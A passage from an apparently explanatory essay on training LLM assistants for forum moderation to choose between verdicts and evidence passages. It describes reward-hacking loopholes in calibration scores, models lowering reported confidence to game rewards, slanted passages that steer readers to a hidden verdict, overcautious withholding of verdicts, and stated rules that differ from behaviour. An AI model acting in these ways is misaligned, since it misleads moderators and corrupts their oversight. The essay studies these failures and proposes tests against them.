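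*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in ordinary conversations. It tested one assistant trained with a language model told to act as a user, and another trained with a simulator fitted to messages from real users. The 283 participants preferred the first to the untrained assistant 51% of the time, which is no better than chance, and the second 58% of the time. Using a larger model to play the user didn't help. The study measured preferences, not the accuracy of decisions, but in both cases an assistant can learn to do well with a simulator that behaves differently from people.

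A model trained for a forum with a simulated moderator will probably favour passages too much, because the simulator processes every quotation with constant attention and has roughly the same knowledge as the assistant. Real people often ignore evidence. In Kim and colleagues' study, most participants never opened a link. Developers should therefore train the simulator on real decisions, including hasty ones. An easy first check is to try the assistant with a different simulator from the one used in training, though the final test still needs people. In Suh and colleagues' experiment, switching simulators exposed the same weakness.

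### Training for calibrated confidence

The model's confidence is one of the most important factors in choosing between passages and a verdict, but ordinary training can make it almost useless. Developers often train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Under this reward, a model scores the same for a wrong guess as for admitting ignorance, and it loses no points for claiming to be certain.

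In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) measured the calibration of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, after ordinary training on mathematics. It answered 47% of questions on other subjects correctly, and its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 48 percentage points. If nearly all of that gap was overconfidence, its stated confidence averaged about 95%, and an assistant like this would give a verdict almost every time.

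Developers can instead penalise badly stated confidence during training, for example with the Brier score from the house-price experiment, (confidence − outcome)². Suppose the model has an 80% chance of being right when it says that a sarcastic reply breaks the rule:

| Stated confidence | Penalty if right | Penalty if wrong | Average penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
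| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The model does best by stating the true probability that it is right. If that probability is p and the stated confidence is q, the average penalty is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is lowest when q equals p.

On its own, the penalty has an obvious loophole. A model that gives a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence gets a penalty of zero, which is a perfect score. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, close it by also rewarding correct answers:

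reward = outcome − (confidence − outcome)²

A model that reports its true chance of being right, p, now scores p² on average. For the sarcastic reply, that is 0.64 for "breach", 0.04 for "no breach" and 0 for an answer certain to be wrong. The model therefore scores highest when it gives the likelier answer and reports its true chance of being right.

Damani and colleagues prove that these incentives work for scoring rules whose penalties are bounded, including the Brier score. They don't work with the logarithmic score, another standard choice, because its penalty has no upper limit. A model with a 60% chance of being right would earn 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07 on average, but it could earn 0 by answering "purple" with 0% confidence.

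The researchers tested the reward on a model with seven billion parameters. The model answered questions using eight paragraphs, after the researchers had removed none, one or both of the paragraphs it needed. Accuracy was 62.1%, almost the same as the 63.0% from ordinary training. The average calibration error fell from 37 points to 3. On six other sets of questions, the error was 21 points, compared with 46 after ordinary training.

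That is a large improvement, but a 21-point error is still far too big for a selection rule. Lee and Lee reduced the error further by having the model also state how confident it was in its reasoning. During training, they penalised confidence in reasoning that led to a wrong answer, and any mismatch between the two confidence figures when the answer was right. With Qwen3-8B, the average error on unfamiliar subjects was 17 points, compared with 22 for Damani and colleagues' method.

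A forum's rule and its members' jokes will be unfamiliar to most models too, so the forum should check the model's confidence against posts that moderators have already judged. If the model is right about only 75% of the posts to which it assigns 90% confidence, the software should treat 90% confidence as 75%.

### Raters who reward decisive answers

Developers also train models on people's ratings, and a rater who can't tell that a verdict is wrong may well prefer it to a set of quotations. *Learning from AVA* (2026) describes reactions to a research assistant that flags insufficient evidence. Most users welcomed this for high-stakes work, but some still felt it slowed them down, and one said, "I don't want the choice being no answer."

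Satisfaction can also rise while people check less. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 180 people in which an assistant asked some participants two questions about their preferences before recommending, for example, an apartment. These participants were more satisfied and felt better understood, but they spent less time reviewing the recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including ones that broke a stated requirement. Asking a clarifying question, such as whether a breach would lead to a ban, could be a useful extra action for a forum's assistant. But training on satisfaction could teach the assistant to ask questions that merely make moderators less careful.

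A developer can test whether raters reward decisiveness over accuracy by showing them a verdict and a set of passages for the same post, and including many posts on which the verdict is wrong. If raters prefer the verdict 70% of the time when it is right and 65% of the time when it is wrong, they are mostly rewarding decisiveness. The developer should then train the model on the accuracy of final decisions instead of on the ratings.

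### Returning passages to avoid being wrong

The opposite failure, returning passages too often, happens when training penalizes wrong verdicts but doesn't account for what happens after the model returns passages. Suppose a right verdict earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 4, and passages earn nothing. A verdict then earns c − 4(1 − c) on average, where c is the chance that it is right, and this is positive only when c is above 80%. A model that is 78% sure will therefore return passages, even to a moderator who would be right only 55% of the time. The forum ends up making more mistakes, even though the model gives fewer wrong verdicts.

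A reward based on the final decision removes this incentive, because the moderator's mistakes lower the reward as much as the model's do. A subtler form of it could remain if training adjusts the model's reported confidence at the same time as its choice between passages and a verdict, because the model could learn to report low confidence whenever passages get a higher reward. Training the confidence first, and keeping it fixed while the model learns to choose, should prevent this.

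The developer can test whether the assistant withholds verdicts needlessly by recording a hidden verdict each time it returns passages. If 92% of these verdicts are right, but moderators who see the passages are right 84% of the time, the assistant is withholding verdicts that would have helped. The developer can also ask for the model's confidence with and without a warning that low confidence will lead to passages, and the two figures should be about the same.

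### Passages that steer the reader

If a model is rewarded when readers decide correctly, slanted passages can earn more reward than fair ones. Suppose the model's hidden verdict is right 90% of the time, and fair passages make readers 80% accurate. If slanted passages lead readers to the hidden verdict 95% of the time, readers' accuracy rises to 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 86%, so training will favour slanted passages. But when the hidden verdict is wrong, readers given slanted passages are right only 5% of the time.

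Banning explicit verdicts doesn't stop this. In the experiment on AI-written posts, the lists could only include features to look for. For a post that described its author as "pumped but pretty nervous", a list could mention "neatly balanced emotional contrasts", which suggest an AI, or informal emotional language, which suggests a person. When Shu and colleagues had a language model pick the better of two lists for AI-written posts, it picked one that suggested a human author more than 83% of the time. People who saw lists from a model trained on such choices recognised only about 46% of the AI-written posts.

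The best protection is probably to give the two tasks to separate components. One would search for evidence on both sides and be rewarded for finding what experienced moderators marked as relevant. The other would choose between passages and a verdict and be rewarded based on readers' decisions, but it couldn't change the passages.

The developer can also test directly whether the passages reveal the model's hidden verdict. The developer chooses posts on which experienced moderators are evenly split, shows only the passages to people who haven't seen the thread, and asks them to guess the verdict. They should be right about half the time if the selection is fair, but if they are right 80% of the time, the passages are effectively conveying the verdict. The developer should also compare the judgments of people who read the passages with those of unaided readers on posts where the hidden verdict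 was wrong.

### Models that help too early

Current training seems to push models to help too much. *AI Assistants Overassist* (Teo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models as teachers of a simulated student, a small model working through 1,500 problems in mathematics, code debugging and brain teasers. The teacher saw the student's reasoning 50 characters at a time, and at each point it could wait or send a single message.

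The teachers intervened on 90% of the problems, after seeing an average of 18% of the student's reasoning. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI has since replaced, intervened on 98% of the problems that the student would have solved alone. About 25% of interventions turned a wrong answer into a right one, and 5% did the reverse.

The researchers also had 25 people teach under the same conditions, using 30 of the brain teasers:

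| | People | Models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intervened | 74% | 94% |
| Share of the student's reasoning seen before intervening | 74% | 24% |
| Messages that revealed the full solution | 5% | 14% |
| Messages that came close to revealing it | 30% | 45% |

Telling the models to intervene only if truly necessary made little difference. But when they were given the student's complete reasoning and told whether the answer was right, they intervened on fewer than 3% of the problems that the student had solved. An assistant on a forum would similarly need a good estimate of the moderator's accuracy, which an instruction to be restrained can't supply.

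Solving a puzzle is quite different from judging a post, and the student here was a language model, which doesn't feel pride or boredom as a person would. A similar benchmark for content could use posts that moderators have already judged unaided. It would measure how often an assistant gives a verdict to someone who would have been right anyway, and how often that verdict changes a right decision to a wrong one.

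### Written rules for choosing the form

A developer can also write the policy down, such as "Return passages if the answer depends on how to read an ambiguous rule. Otherwise, give a verdict if you are at least 90% sure." Moderators can read and challenge a written policy far more easily than one hidden in a model's parameters. However, *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* points out that rules work poorly when conditions change.

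Models don't always follow the rules they state. *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small Llama model that said it would refuse requests involving discrimination and then complied with one. The paper's method has the model describe how it handles a type of request and rewards it when the description matches its behaviour. Training can change the description, the behaviour or both. When the descriptions were trained, another model could use them to predict refusals with 92% accuracy, up from 36%. Training the behaviour instead cut the failure rate on a test with harmful requests from 15% to 0.5%.

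The same method could train an assistant to follow its stated rule about verdicts, although nobody has shown that it works for this. Consistency also wouldn't make the rule a good one, since an assistant that says it will always give a verdict, and always does, would get a perfect score.

Another option is to enforce the rule from outside the model. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (Pisan, 2026) describes a programming tutor that must withhold solutions even when a frustrated student demands them. Instructions alone weren't reliable enough. In the final system, a separate program with no language model limits how much help each reply can give, on an eight-level scale. A filter removes solution code, and a second language model checks risky replies.

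On the cycling forum, a small program could likewise use the model's corrected confidence and the moderator's record to choose between passages and a verdict. The language model would write the reply, and a checker would reject any set of passages that included a remark like "this clearly goes beyond criticism". The forum could then change its threshold, or require passages for every post about pursuit, without retraining the model.
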